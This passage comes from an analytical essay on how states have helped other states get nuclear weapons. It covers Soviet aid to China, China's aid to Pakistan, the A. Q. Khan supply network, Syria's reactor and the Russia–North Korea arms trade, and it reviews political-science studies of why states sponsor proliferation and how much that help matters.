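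They attribute Khrushchev's generosity to his position at home. In June 1957 he defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and he needed the support of foreign communist parties. Mao gave his in early July, and on 22 July the Soviet government told China it was willing to help with new weapons. The sequence is well documented, but the motive is inferred from it. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes a different bargain, in which China backed Soviet disarmament proposals in return for nuclear technology. The two explanations are compatible, because Khrushchev could have wanted Chinese support on both matters.

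The relationship deteriorated in the summer of 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. China also delayed handing over an unexploded American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and when it arrived a key part was missing. Soviet officials then stalled on delivering the model bomb. They asked China to build a secure storeroom for it, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. According to a Russian oral history, the model sat in sealed railway wagons for about half a year, pending an order to send it.

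The order never came. On 20 June 1959 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) wrote to the Chinese party that sending the bomb could wreck talks with the West on a nuclear test ban, and that China would not need the technical data for at least two years. The text of the letter survives in the Chinese foreign ministry's archive, so the evidence for the cancellation is as good as any in these cases. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet nuclear specialist had gone home, and most had taken their blueprints with them.

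China had to do the rest alone. Of 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help with, only nine were complete in September 1960, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start designs over. Even so, China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964.

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have built a bomb by 1964 without Soviet aid. *China's Nuclear Programme* argues that China did not depend on the aid, because its own strengths kept the programme on course after the Soviets left. But this mainly shows that the aid ended too late to stop the programme, not how China would have fared without the reactor, training and plant designs it had already received. A Soviet embassy official later called the cancellation a blunder because it came too late to prevent a Chinese bomb and ended Moscow's remaining influence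 over the project.

### China and Pakistan

China has never acknowledged helping Pakistan build a bomb. Its diplomats said it did not help any country develop nuclear weapons, and in 1982 they refused to give the United States a clear answer about Pakistan. China and Pakistan also had lawful civil nuclear dealings. By 1977 China was offering fuel services and technical help for a Pakistani power reactor, and the two countries later signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

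American officials grew more confident over time that China was involved in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. In December 1979, the CIA's *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (1979) offered no hard evidence. By June 1983, the State Department believed that the two countries had cooperated on producing material for bombs and "possibly also nuclear weapon design" (quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, 2009). A heavily censored 1983 intelligence estimate, reported by Rediff (2013), traced the arrangement to a verbal Chinese promise in 1974 and a hedged commitment in 1976.

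The most detailed account comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who wrote that in 1982 China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and the blueprint of a simple weapon that China had already tested. Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts* describes this as enough uranium for two bombs. Hans Kristensen, an expert it cites, knew of no other case in which a nuclear-weapon state had given another country such material for military use. Khan had reason to stress the role of governments, because Pakistan had blamed him personally for its nuclear exports.

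Physical evidence supports Khan's claim about the blueprint. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, American and British intelligence found Chinese-language material among the weapon design papers Libya had received from Pakistan (National Security Archive, 2004). The public evidence for his claim about the uranium is little more than his word. The 1983 reports make Chinese help with enrichment plausible, but they do not confirm that China delivered finished material.

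China's reasons for helping are largely inferred. Both countries had fought India, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since 1965. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a nuclear-armed Pakistan would have been a useful counterweight for China. Pakistan may also have helped China with centrifuges in return, according to Khan's account as reported by the Deccan Herald. If so, each state supplied something the other lacked.

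Pakistan still had to produce its own bomb material in quantity, which it did at an enrichment plant at Kahuta. It built the plant with centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts that its agents bought abroad. The purchases were extensive enough that President Ronald Reagan sent an envoy to confront Pakistan's ruler about them in July 1982, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. According to the 1983 estimate, Pakistan could develop a weapon without China. Chinese design and test data mattered more for giving Pakistan confidence in a weapon it did not test until 1998.

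This supply has no clear end date. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and gave the United States assurances about its nuclear exports, but American officials raised new reports of help to Pakistan in 1989 and again after China joined the NPT in 1992. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets for centrifuges. The National Security Archive suggests that the central government may not have controlled the sale, which would make it a different kind of problem from the transfer Khan described. In 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants outside international safeguards.

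### How civil cooperation can prepare a weapons programme

Civil nuclear cooperation gives a recipient an innocent explanation for things it could not otherwise hide, such as foreign engineers, large building sites and shipments of uranium. Israel obtained a small research reactor from the United States under Atoms for Peace, an American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. In 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat. He may have been referring to Dimona, but US intelligence assumed he meant the one supplied by the United States.

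Cooperation also trains people. When the leading Soviet adviser arrived at China's main nuclear institute in 1957, it had about 60 nuclear physicists. When the adviser left two and a half years later, it had 6,000 specialists, by the count of the institute's former head. The Soviet government may have been sincere in 1955 when it offered only peaceful help, but its intentions did not limit how the Chinese could later use their training.

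West Germany signed the most disputed civil nuclear agreement of the period with Brazil on 27 June 1975. Brazil planned to buy up to eight large power reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. Because Brazil had a military government and had refused to join the NPT, the United States feared that it was buying the means to build a bomb. President Jimmy Carter pressed both governments to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants. France gave up similar reprocessing sales to South Korea and Pakistan, but the West German government kept to its contract. It had some reason to think the deal was safe, because Brazil had promised not to use the German technology for any nuclear explosive. A safeguards agreement with the IAEA also covered the plants and any that Brazil might later build with the same know-how.

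Brazil got much less than it had planned. Only one of the reactors, Angra 2, has entered service, in the early 2000s. The German enrichment process never worked on a commercial scale, and Brazil did not build the reprocessing plant. But from about 1979 the armed forces ran a parallel programme outside safeguards, in which the navy developed its own centrifuges. President José Sarney announced in 1987 that Brazil could enrich uranium. In 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug, apparently for a nuclear test.

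The German deal did not directly supply a bomb programme. The Brazilian navy's centrifuges used a different process from the one West Germany had sold, and there is no good evidence that Brazil took material from the safeguarded plants. Skills probably did pass from one programme to the other, since some Brazilian specialists had trained in Germany, but nobody has measured how much this helped. The agreement controlled plants and materials fairly well but could do little to control how trained engineers later used their skills.

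### Consent rights in American agreements

American rules on nuclear cooperation became much stricter after India's nuclear test in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. It had promised both suppliers to use their help peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened the requirements for nuclear cooperation agreements in Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

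A country that wants American reactors or fuel must now rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. If it is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those that have nothing to do with the United States. It must protect the material against theft and keep safeguards on what it receives even if the agreement ends. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. The president may exempt a country from some of these conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

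Consent rights bar the recipient from enriching or reprocessing American-supplied uranium, or passing it to a third country, unless the United States agrees. The same applies to plutonium that forms in an American-supplied reactor, even if the uranium came from elsewhere. The United States gave Japan advance permission to reprocess in their 1988 agreement, but for decades refused it to South Korea. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess at all, which the law does not require. A re-export licence for an AI chip is narrower than a nuclear consent right, because it covers where the chip goes but not what its user computes.

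Civil agreements can also give a supplier some influence over a sponsor. China wanted American reactor technology and signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985, but Congress barred exports until a president certified that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. American companies had to wait until 1998, after the Clinton administration concluded that Chinese policy had improved. China's attitude had changed for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of American reactors contributed.

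All these conditions work only if the buyer cannot get better terms from another supplier. In 1956 Israel asked the United States for a reactor of the kind it later built at Dimona. Cohen and Burr found that Israel dropped the request once it was clear that the Americans would insist on strict safeguards, and France then supplied a reactor without them. After the 1978 law, the United States withheld fuel for Angra 1, an American-built reactor in Brazil, because Brazil would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear work. Brazil bought the fuel in Europe, and accepted full safeguards only in 1991, after it and Argentina had agreed to inspect each other.

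## When recipients become suppliers

China helped Pakistan with enrichment in the early 1980s. In 1987 the network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, sold centrifuge designs to Iran. Export controls at the time rested on the idea that a few advanced countries had the technology and could agree to withhold it. In 2004 Braun and Chyba argued that this idea was out of date. They wrote that as recently as 1990 an analyst could say that the newer suppliers had little of value to sell and were mostly cautious about selling it, but that neither was true any longer.

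### How a proliferation ring works

Braun and Chyba described two proliferation rings, in which each state traded what it had for what it lacked. One ring traded missiles and centred on North Korea, which bought several Soviet-made Scuds from Egypt in the late 1970s, copied and improved them, and then sold missiles to Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Syria, Yemen and Egypt itself. The other centred on Pakistan and traded centrifuge technology in the 1990s. Some states belonged to both, so a buyer could in principle get an enrichment plant, a warhead design and a missile without going to any established supplier.

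Members of a ring also save time. Pakistan started its programme in 1972 and first made highly enriched uranium in about 1985. The CIA estimated in 2002 that North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme in 2000 and could have a plant working by the middle of the decade, which would have been less than half the time Pakistan took. Outsiders first saw a plant in November 2010, when North Korea showed a hall of centrifuges to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, though it may already have had others in secret.

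The rings never became self-sufficient. By 2001 North Korea had centrifuge designs but was still trying to buy the metal abroad. Its agents reportedly bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company for a planned 4,000 or so centrifuges, and the freight papers named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer. Authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. Export controls had failed to keep the designs from North Korea, but they could still slow its access to materials.

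### Missiles for centrifuges

Pakistan wanted a way to carry nuclear weapons deep into India. It had 40 American F-16 aircraft and more on order, but Indian air defences might shoot them down. A 1985 American law made aid depend on the president certifying every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying this, and Pakistan lost most military aid and the additional aircraft. It had also agreed to buy 34 missiles from China, but these could fly only 300 kilometres, and the United States was pressing China to stop such sales. North Korea's Nodong could fly at least 1,000 kilometres. American restrictions on aircraft and pressure on China therefore probably helped to push Pakistan towards North Korea, over which the United States had much less influence.

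North Korea had a reason to want centrifuges because it had agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, and enriching uranium was a second route to a bomb and easier to hide. In April 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, its version of the Nodong missile. Because Pakistan was short of foreign currency that year, Braun and Chyba think it may have traded enrichment technology for the missile.

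The transfer of centrifuges is no longer in serious dispute. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler from 1999 to 2008, wrote in his memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen of them. But he insisted that Pakistan had paid cash for the missiles, that the government had made no nuclear deal in return, and that Khan had sold the centrifuges on his own. Braun and Chyba describe a single barter, but much of their evidence comes from unnamed officials, and they can date the agreement only to between 1993 and 1997. Some analysts have also speculated that Pakistan used North Korean plutonium in one of its 1998 nuclear tests, but nobody has proved it.

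### The Khan network as a supply chain

Khan brought lists of component suppliers from the Netherlands in 1975, along with the centrifuge designs. He first used these contacts to buy parts for Pakistan. His laboratory developed two models from the European designs, and as Pakistan moved to the newer one, it had old machines to spare.

Iran was the network's first customer. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. They then struggled to buy the parts themselves, so in 1993 they came back for complete machines. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of the network's trade and money, later admitted selling Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani equipment in 1994 and 1995. There is also physical evidence for a foreign source. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched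 uranium at two Iranian sites. Iran denied making the uranium and said the traces had come with equipment it had bought abroad, thereby acknowledging a foreign supplier.

Libya's order in the 1990s was much larger, because Libya wanted an entire enrichment plant and had little industry to help build one. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the order at 10,000 centrifuges, with around a million parts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), a summary of a panel discussion, puts it at 6,000. Surplus from Pakistan could not fill an order of either size, so the network had the parts made elsewhere.

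The network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops, chosen for their machinery and materials, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, machined many of the centrifuge parts, and a Turkish firm bought motors and electrical equipment. A South African company worked on the system that would run the centrifuges. The system could operate 1,000 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. European engineers, some of whom had known Khan since the 1970s, provided advice and supervision. Trading companies in Dubai received the goods and sent them on, which hid the destination from the factories and the origin from customs officers. The network also sold Libya a warhead design. Braun and Chyba put its total earnings from Libya at about $100 million.

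David Albright, a nuclear analyst on the Carnegie panel, thought most of the companies did not know what they were part of. Scomi said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, which was plausible because its parent company served that industry. The Malaysian police noted in a 2004 report, republished by Iran Watch, that the company's parts could not make a complete centrifuge on their own. That helped the company's defence, but the network did not need any single workshop to make a whole machine.

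There is no good evidence that the governments of Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates sponsored the trade. Neither country had a comprehensive export control law at the time. The Emirates adopted its first controls after the United States threatened to require licences for many more American exports to the country.

### The seizure of the BBC China

By 2003 the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory. Sanger and Bonner report in the New York Times that American satellites followed five containers of centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Dubai. There the network relabelled them "used machinery" and loaded them onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, Italian authorities removed the containers at Taranto. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* says the CIA and the British intelligence service MI6 had arranged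 the seizure together.

The German owner of the BBC China agreed to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials could search it under Italian law rather than rely on disputed powers at sea. This made the ship easier to deal with than the So San, which the United States had released with its missiles ten months earlier.

The operation still missed a lot. The shipment was the factory's fourth, and the Italians overlooked the Turkish-supplied parts on the same ship, which became known only when the ship docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

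Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times says the seizure spurred the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to do so. But Libya had been negotiating for years to end sanctions and had approached Britain about its weapons in March, seven months before the seizure. The seizure more likely hurried the decision than caused it, because Gaddafi could no longer hope to keep the enrichment plant out of the talks. His decision damaged the network far more than the loss of five containers did, because Libya handed over equipment and documents that exposed its suppliers.

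### What the Pakistani state knew

In February 2004 Khan said on Pakistani television that he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later withdrew the confession, saying at different times that he had permission or that his associates made the transfers without him. The government has always denied authorising the sales. According to the Carnegie summary, neither side has offered proof.

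The evidence of official involvement is strongest for the exchange with North Korea. Braun and Chyba think it would be surprising if Khan's laboratory had arranged it alone, since it concerned the missiles that would carry Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Centrifuge cooperation with other countries continued under three Pakistani governments, which makes it harder to believe that officials did not know. A former army chief, Aslam Beg, has said that Pakistan wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. That would give the state a motive for helping Iran as well, though it does not show that anyone ordered it.

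According to Dawn, Tahir told Malaysian police that uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, was flown from Pakistan to Libya in about 2001. Putting such a cargo on an aircraft would have been hard without help from officials. However, Tahir was repeating what Khan had told him, and other reports say that North Korea supplied the gas.

There is also evidence that Khan had a lot of freedom. Clinton administration officials reportedly doubted that the Pakistani government fully controlled its nuclear laboratories. The programme was secret, and Khan's laboratory competed with the country's atomic energy commission, so few outsiders could check what he bought or sold. Pakistan had no obvious strategic reason to arm Libya, but the people in the network stood to make money. Most of the parts for Libya came from factories outside Pakistan, where the army would have been less likely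 to notice them.

Albright's view fits this evidence best. He concludes that someone above Khan approved at least some of the transfers to North Korea, but that the government did not approve the sales to Libya or most of those to Iran. Pakistan's later conduct was mixed. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, and Pakistan passed a stronger export control law in 2004. But by keeping Khan from investigators, the government also protected anyone who had worked with him.

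### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of Syria's eastern Deir el-Zour province. The following April, American intelligence officials said the building had held a nearly operational nuclear reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help (Malvisi, 2026, *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program*). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied this and cleared the site. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board reported Syria to the UN Security Council over the objections of Russia and China, but the Council took no action.

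Firmer evidence came after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let the inspectors in. In August 2026 they examined cooling infrastructure that Syria had uncovered at the site and found it consistent with a reactor's. The agency then reported that the old government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store (ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026)).

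The new government had told the agency about the store in July. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. Some 55 tonnes was in fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The fuel came from the plant in Syria (CNA's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)), so Syria was setting up fuel production as well as a reactor. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the design "very efficient" at producing material for weapons but said the agency could not judge intentions. Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant, and the American officials who briefed reporters in 2008 had not found one.

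These findings are about what Syria built and hid, while the evidence for North Korea's part still comes mainly from the 2008 briefing. The briefing included photographs from inside the building, which showed that it closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Another photograph showed a manager from Yongbyon with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Most outside experts accept that North Korea was involved.

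Nobody has established who paid for the reactor. In 2009 Hans Rühle, a former head of planning at the German defence ministry, wrote in a Swiss newspaper that Iran had financed the project, and he cited an Israeli estimate of one to two billion dollars. He said a defector had revealed Iran's role, but no payment records have become public. Syria could also have paid for the reactor, as it had paid for North Korean missiles. If Iran did pay, it may have wanted a share of the plutonium, which would have made Syria a host state for Iran as well as North Korea's customer.

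North Korea faced few consequences for its role. In October 2006, almost a year before the air strike, the Security Council had banned it from exporting nuclear equipment, so any supplies after that date broke a binding resolution. But the United States was trying to persuade North Korea to close the Yongbyon reactor, and in October 2008 it took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep those talks going.

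### Russia, North Korea and Iran

Russia, unlike the states in Braun and Chyba's proliferation rings, belongs to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. But its war in Ukraine has made it a customer of North Korea and Iran, which both once depended on Soviet or Russian technology.

The fullest account of the North Korean trade comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up in October 2024. Its *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) says that North Korea has sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods since September 2023, as well as at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 soldiers in 2024. One of the governments estimated that ships carried up to 9 million artillery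 shells and rockets to Russia in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, but counted only the main calibres.

In return, Russia has supplied North Korea with at least one Pantsir air defence vehicle and equipment for jamming electronic signals. It has also shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which has helped to improve their guidance. The data may be worth more to North Korea than the vehicle, since North Korea could not test its missiles against modern air defences at home. Customs officers also cannot intercept the data.

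The evidence is better for what North Korea sent than for what it received. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined missile remains in Ukraine and found Korean lettering and a mark that probably meant 2024 in the North Korean calendar. It also found recently made foreign components, so North Korea still relied on parts from outside the ring. Much of the account of what Russian technology North Korea received comes from governments that the report does not name.

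Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones, which Russia began firing at Ukraine in 2022. Russia then started making them itself at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, so Iran had exported the ability to make the drones as well as the drones themselves. Iran received Russian training aircraft in 2023. In September 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Russia was also sharing nuclear and space technology with Iran, but he gave no details. Iran's nuclear gains are therefore much less certain than Russia's gains in drones.

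North Koreans now work at Alabuga too. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) reports that they make military drones there, and that Russia has created a student visa scheme to disguise North Korean workers. It estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers were in Russia at the end of 2025, most of them presumably in ordinary jobs. Those who build drones could take useful skills home. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said in June 2025 that Russia had also agreed to help North Korea start producing Shahed-type drones itself. If that happens, an Iranian design will have reached North Korea through Russia.

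### When the sponsor has a veto

Russia voted for all ten resolutions that imposed sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. A UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions from 2009 and published 20 reports. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions should have an expiry date. The MSMT governments say that Russia wanted to stop the panel from investigating its arms purchases. They are Russia's opponents in the war, but the timing supports their claim, because the panel had started to report on the Russian ships involved.

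The veto ended the panel, which needed a new vote every year, but left the sanctions in force because they have no end date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The Council's sanctions committee also still exists and amended an entry on its list in November 2026 (Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026)). But the committee decides by consensus, so Russia can keep its own suppliers off the list.

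The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had planned for this problem. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so Russia could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise it, and the procedure provided no way to make Russia comply with the restored sanctions.

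Monitoring has also changed. The UN panel had eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, which made its findings harder to dismiss as Western accusations. The MSMT can publish without Russia's consent, but it consists only of the United States and its partners. North Korea has called it a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea also says that its military cooperation is lawful under its 2024 treaty with Russia (StratNews Global, *North Korea Defends Russia Ties As Legal, Criticises UN Report*). That argument is weak, because members' obligations under the UN Charter take priority over their other treaties. But no court can easily force Russia to accept this, and the Security Council cannot act against Russia without its agreement.

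Publicity has not stopped North Korea either. In October 2025 the MSMT reported on North Korea's cyber theft. Over the next three months the country stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US figure in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) cites a South Korean rights group that says banned coal exports have also recovered, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. The group links the recovery to the lack of UN oversight, but it would be hard to separate that cause from weaker enforcement by China and Russia themselves.

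The reports are more useful with governments that have something to lose. Before publishing its findings on workers, the MSMT contacted 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. The United States has pressed Cambodia to enforce the sanctions, and according to a US memorandum, Cambodia has seized three ships carrying North Korean cargo (Kim 2026, *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says*).

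There is much less pressure left to apply to Russia. In October 2026 the European Union penalised Russian companies for helping North Korea's weapons programmes, according to *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs* (Reddy, 2026). The listings were a small part of a package covering 1,569 people and organisations, most of them in Russia's arms industry. Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the war, so helping North Korea added little to the penalties it faced.

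## Why states sponsor others, and how much the help matters

Russia could help North Korea with little further penalty because it was already under heavy sanctions. But this does not explain why a government would want to help, since a state that receives weapons technology may later threaten its supplier. Political scientists have looked for motives by comparing known cases of nuclear assistance with cases in which a capable supplier gave none. They have used similar data to estimate how much the help contributed to getting a bomb. Only a dozen states received the most dangerous kinds of help in the twentieth century, so both sets of results depend on a few countries.

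### Kroenig's three conditions

Kroenig (2010) bases his theory in *Exporting the Bomb* on the idea that a new nuclear power hurts strong states more than weak ones. He defines a strong state as one that could send troops into the country that wants the bomb. If that country gets the bomb, the strong state can no longer easily invade it or threaten to. The strong state may be drawn into a nuclear crisis in the region, and it has to devote diplomatic and intelligence effort to the new arsenal. It also loses influence over allies that get their own bombs, because they need its protection less. A state too weak to invade avoids these harms, and it may benefit if a stronger rival suffers them.

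From this, Kroenig derived three conditions that make a state more likely to supply sensitive nuclear assistance: the supplier cannot project military power over the recipient, the two have a common enemy, and the supplier does not depend on a superpower that could press it to stop. In a statistical study of the same title, Kroenig (2009) compared pairs of states that made such transfers between 1951 and 2000 with pairs that did not, and found support for all three conditions. According to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), members of the NPT were also less likely to supply such help, while economic motives seemed to matter little. The treaty may not have caused that restraint, since a government that plans such exports has a reason to stay out, and France and China did not join until 1992.

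The data are better at showing which conditions matter than how much they matter, because there have been so few transfers. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a companion study, lists fourteen supplier-recipient pairs up to 2000, involving twelve recipients. France, China or Pakistan was the supplier in eleven of the pairs, so a habit of French policy, for example, could be mistaken for a general rule about states.

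Some of the other pairs fit badly. The Soviet Union was a superpower that shared a long border with China, so a common enemy is the only one of Kroenig's conditions that clearly applies. Kroenig says the Soviet government helped partly because it feared an American attack on China after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, but it had promised the help ten months before the crisis and began to hold back afterwards. West Germany and Italy depended on the United States for their defence, yet they sold sensitive technology to Brazil and Iraq. A few exceptions do not refute Kroenig's claims, which are about probabilities, but they are harder to dismiss when there are only fourteen pairs.

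The theory implies that a controlling state's warnings that proliferation endangers everyone are unlikely to persuade a government that expects to gain from it. In 2010 American officials wondered why Russia and China were reluctant to press Iran over its nuclear programme. Kroenig argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten them less than it would threaten the United States, and might even benefit them by constraining American power. In a later study of great-power policy from 1945 to 2000, Kroenig found that a great power's ability to project power over a country explained its opposition to that country's nuclear programme better than political friendship or hostility did. Security guarantees may be more effective than warnings, because a supplier that relies on a superpower could lose its protection.

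### Money, rival sellers and divided governments

Kroenig points out that states supplying nuclear technology often charged little or nothing, although analysts had often assumed that they sold it because they needed money. The Soviet Union, for example, lent China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants. But strategic and financial motives can combine. France helped Israel because it wanted to strengthen an enemy of Egypt, and it also took a large cash payment. A government may choose which buyers to consider on strategic grounds, then decide whether to go ahead with the sale based on the money.

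Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy who reviewed Kroenig's book, thought the theory explained France very well. Historians can use the French archives to learn who made the decisions and why. He was less convinced about Pakistan, where it is unclear whose strategy an analyst should study. Kroenig calls Pakistan's supply to Iran, Libya and North Korea state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term". But if the government did not approve the sales to Libya, as David Albright concluded, the Libyan case is not evidence of why governments sponsor others. Wellerstein also noted that a sum too small to matter to a state can strongly tempt an individual, and national economic statistics cannot show that.

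Commercial competition better explains the European sales of the 1970s. Six of Kroenig's fourteen pairs are transfers by France, Italy or West Germany that began between 1971 and 1980, and several of them have no obvious common enemy. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear exporters mainly want market share. When there are many exporters, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions on how it uses the goods. She calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers that makes four compete at a time can choose among 210 combinations. Even a buyer that talks to only one seller has an advantage, because the seller knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

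Gheorghe argues that great powers try to restrict this trade and are most effective when one power dominates the world. She counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union were mostly too hostile to cooperate. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after relations had improved. Between 1991 and 2014, when the United States was dominant, one state acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase again as power becomes more evenly spread.

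These totals are weak evidence about the effect of competition alone, because the first seven include the United States, which built its bomb before there were any nuclear exporters, and because the NPT changed what buyers and sellers could do after 1970. Her argument is more convincing about the terms a buyer can get, since Israel and Brazil escaped American conditions by turning to European suppliers. Kroenig's conditions help explain which governments are willing to supply, while competition affects how much they supply and how lenient their terms are.

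Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that strategy also influenced ordinary civil nuclear trade. Suppliers favoured their allies and states that shared an enemy with them, and were less likely to sell to states they were in conflict with. His model did not predict France's and Italy's agreements with Iraq in 1974 and 1975, or West Germany's with Brazil in 1975. Because Iraq had oil, Fuhrmann tested whether oil producers generally received more nuclear help, but found no significant support for the idea. Oil could still have mattered to France and Italy, which signed soon after its price rose in 1973.

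### Patrons that tolerate a programme

Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) describes four ways of pursuing nuclear weapons. A state in sheltered pursuit relies on a major power's protection, a hedging state develops the technology but puts off the decision to build a bomb, a sprinter builds one openly and as fast as it can, and a hider works in secret. According to NDU Press, Narang thinks a state's choice depends on the threats it faces, its defence treaties, domestic agreement about the bomb, its vulnerability to attack and whether a superpower's protection is available.

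Shelter mainly helps a state by giving it time to build a weapon. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), Narang explains that hiding makes a programme less efficient and gives other countries a chance to discover it. A sheltered state has less to fear from discovery, because its patron can hold back sanctions and discourage others from attacking. The United States protected Pakistan in this way until 1990, when it cut off most military aid. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to the same year, so the protection lasted long enough for Pakistan to build one.

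This complicates Kroenig's claim that superpowers oppose proliferation everywhere. The United States had a lot to lose from new nuclear states, but it sometimes cared more about getting something else from them. Sources disagree about how willingly it tolerated Israel's programme. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* attributes Israel's success partly to tacit support, whereas Wellerstein says the United States accepted the idea of an Israeli bomb only when it was too late to prevent one.

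All three of Narang's sheltered states, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, eventually acquired nuclear weapons. Three cases are too few to show how much the shelter contributed, especially because each state also received outside technical help. The strategies can also overlap. North Korea hid much of its work even though Chinese protection made it harder for others to punish the country.

### Kroenig's estimate of the effect

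In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig turned from the motives for nuclear assistance to its results. He expected assistance to work because a recipient can copy a proven design, learn from experienced engineers and save money, and may finish before other states can stop it. To test this, he recorded for the years 1945 to 2000 whether each state had ever received sensitive assistance and in which year, if any, it acquired a nuclear weapon. He counted a state as acquiring one when it first tested a device or assembled a deliverable weapon.

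Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how much assistance multiplies the chance that a state without the bomb will get one in a given year. Recipients were about eight times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as otherwise similar states, an increase of 711 per cent. The model's coefficient for assistance was 2.093, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the multiplier of about 8.1. The model took account of differences in wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade.

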